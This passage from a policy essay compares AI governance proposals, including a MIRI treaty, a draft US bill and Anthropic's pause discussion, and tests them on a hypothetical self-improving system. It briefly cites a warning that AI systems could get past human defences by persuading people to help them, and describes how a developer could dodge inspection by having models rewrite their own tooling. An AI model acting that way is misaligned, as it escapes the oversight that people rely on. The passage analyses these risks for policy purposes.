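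Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump still opposed global regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement matters for the use of weapons but does not limit how either country develops AI.

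Trump's objection to global rules does not rule out a deal between two countries, and the MIRI treaty starts with one. He would find the UN institution proposed in the leaders' call much harder to accept. But the treaty would also approve sales of AI chips between its members by default. The United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Access to chips would give China a strong reason to join, but the United States would lose one of its main advantages.

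The MIRI team describes possible stages on the way to a treaty. The first consists of joint declarations and secure channels between officials, and the talks of 2026 have roughly reached it. In later stages, each country would warn the other before a large training run, and then they would test ways of checking chips together. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, wants governments to invest in hardware verification now, so that the technology is ready if the two countries become willing to use it.

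### Objections

#### Concentrated power

A body that can forbid AI development needs to know a lot about companies and researchers, and could abuse that knowledge. The MIRI team admits that its treaty creates some risk of authoritarian misuse, but thinks the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people might end up controlling an obedient superintelligence. That is a good reason to prefer the treaty to an unregulated race, but a weaker defence of its voting rules, which would let the United States and China, with about a fifth of the world's people, amend the text together without any other member's consent. A wider council would be slower, but other countries would have more reason to trust it.

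#### A lead frozen in place

A halt keeps today's leaders ahead, and Chinese observers have noticed. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares days before it discussed a pause. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice the American lead in AI. He may have meant to reassure Washington, but an official in Beijing could take this as a reason to refuse a slowdown.

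The fear is reasonable, and the answer is probably to compensate whoever is behind. The MIRI treaty would give members access to chips and existing AI services, and deny chips to countries that stay outside. That access would be a real benefit, but countries without data centres would depend on those that have them.

#### An advantage for cheats

If careful developers stop and others continue, the others gain the lead. The MIRI team estimated in 2025 that an American pause would give about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact limited to the two countries would give perhaps a couple of years. Verification reduces this problem but does not remove it. The parties to an agreement do not need to detect every violation, but they do need to detect serious ones early enough to respond before the violator gains a decisive lead. That becomes harder as AI research speeds up,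 because a secret project can achieve more in the same time.

#### Lost benefits

Many people could die during a long halt whom advanced AI would have saved. On the extreme assumption that superintelligence would end all deaths at once, each year of delay would mean about 62 million deaths. A 20-year halt would then mean about 1.2 billion deaths, as many as the expected deaths from a 15% chance of killing everyone alive today. The MIRI team argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and that a halt might have to last decades. Under the same assumption, if only people alive today are counted, a 10% risk would justify a halt of about 13 years but not one of 20.

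Both assumptions favour a shorter halt, and the treaty would still allow AI for specific uses such as medical diagnosis. But the calculation shows that the length of a halt needs its own justification, since supporting a five-year delay does not commit someone to a thirty-year one.

#### Resilience instead of permission

Some people would rather make society harder to damage than decide who may build which AI systems. Software companies can repair security holes, and governments can stockpile vaccines and prepare to restore power grids. Societies handle most dangerous technologies with measures like these. Such measures help protect against AI from any developer, including those who would ignore a treaty, and they don't require anyone to trust a regulator to judge a safety case.

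The MIRI team replies that attack may take far fewer resources than defence for some technologies, such as biological weapons. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers might have time to strike first. Bengio told a meeting at the UN that if AI kept improving without a solution to alignment, some systems would almost certainly get past human defences, perhaps by persuading people to help them (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026)).

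Resilience is worth paying for whatever governments decide about permission, because it limits the damage from smaller accidents and misuse. But it is a poor substitute for a launch decision. Resilience helps people recover from harm, and launches need review because recovery might be impossible.

### One application, eight answers

Suppose a company wants to run a self-improving system in its own data centres for six months. Each model would train its successor without waiting for human approval, and the largest run would use 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In its safety case, the company estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a thousand. Outside reviewers see a 20% chance that the argument is flawed and put the total risk at about 2%. A foreign rival is about six months behind. These figures are invented. The table adds the draft American bill to the seven proposals.

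| Proposal | What happens to the application | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' red line | It fails, because nobody approves each successor | A person approves and assists each step |
| Superintelligence statement | It fails if the system might become superintelligent | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | It fails, because the largest run is 100 times over the limit | An exemption that neither the United States nor China vetoes |
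| Anthropic, June 2026 | Nobody rules on it, and the company asks whether its rivals will stop | A pause by rivals that others can verify |
| Amodei | Evaluators study the system and report on it | Agreed limits on the speed of progress |
| Leaders' call | States meet if the system crosses a threshold | Whatever the states then agree |
| AI Safety Connect | The authority refuses unless the company demonstrates safety | Better evidence |
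| Draft American bill | It goes ahead unless the government wins in court | Proof of an imminent catastrophe |

The company could get around some of these rules by changing its plan slightly. If an engineer signed a form before each new model began work, the plan might not cross the scientists' red line, even if she understood little of what she was signing. If the company also promised to stop before the system became superintelligent, the October 2025 statement would no longer clearly apply, although nobody knows how to tell in advance where that point is.

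The treaty would be harder to enforce if the company trained no new models and instead had its existing ones rewrite the software around them, such as the instructions and tools they use. The system might become considerably more capable without any training run for inspectors to approve. The treaty's research rules might still forbid the project, but inspectors would have to notice it among the permitted work on the same chips.

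Suppose the company keeps its original plan but spends a year improving its evidence, and the reviewers lower their estimate from 2% to 0.1%. Under AI Safety Connect's proposal, the authority might reasonably change its answer. Under the treaty, the company would still need an exemption however good its evidence was, because the run would still be 100 times over the limit. Under the American bill, the extra year would have gained the company nothing, because it could have started at 2% unless the government had persuaded a judge to stop it.
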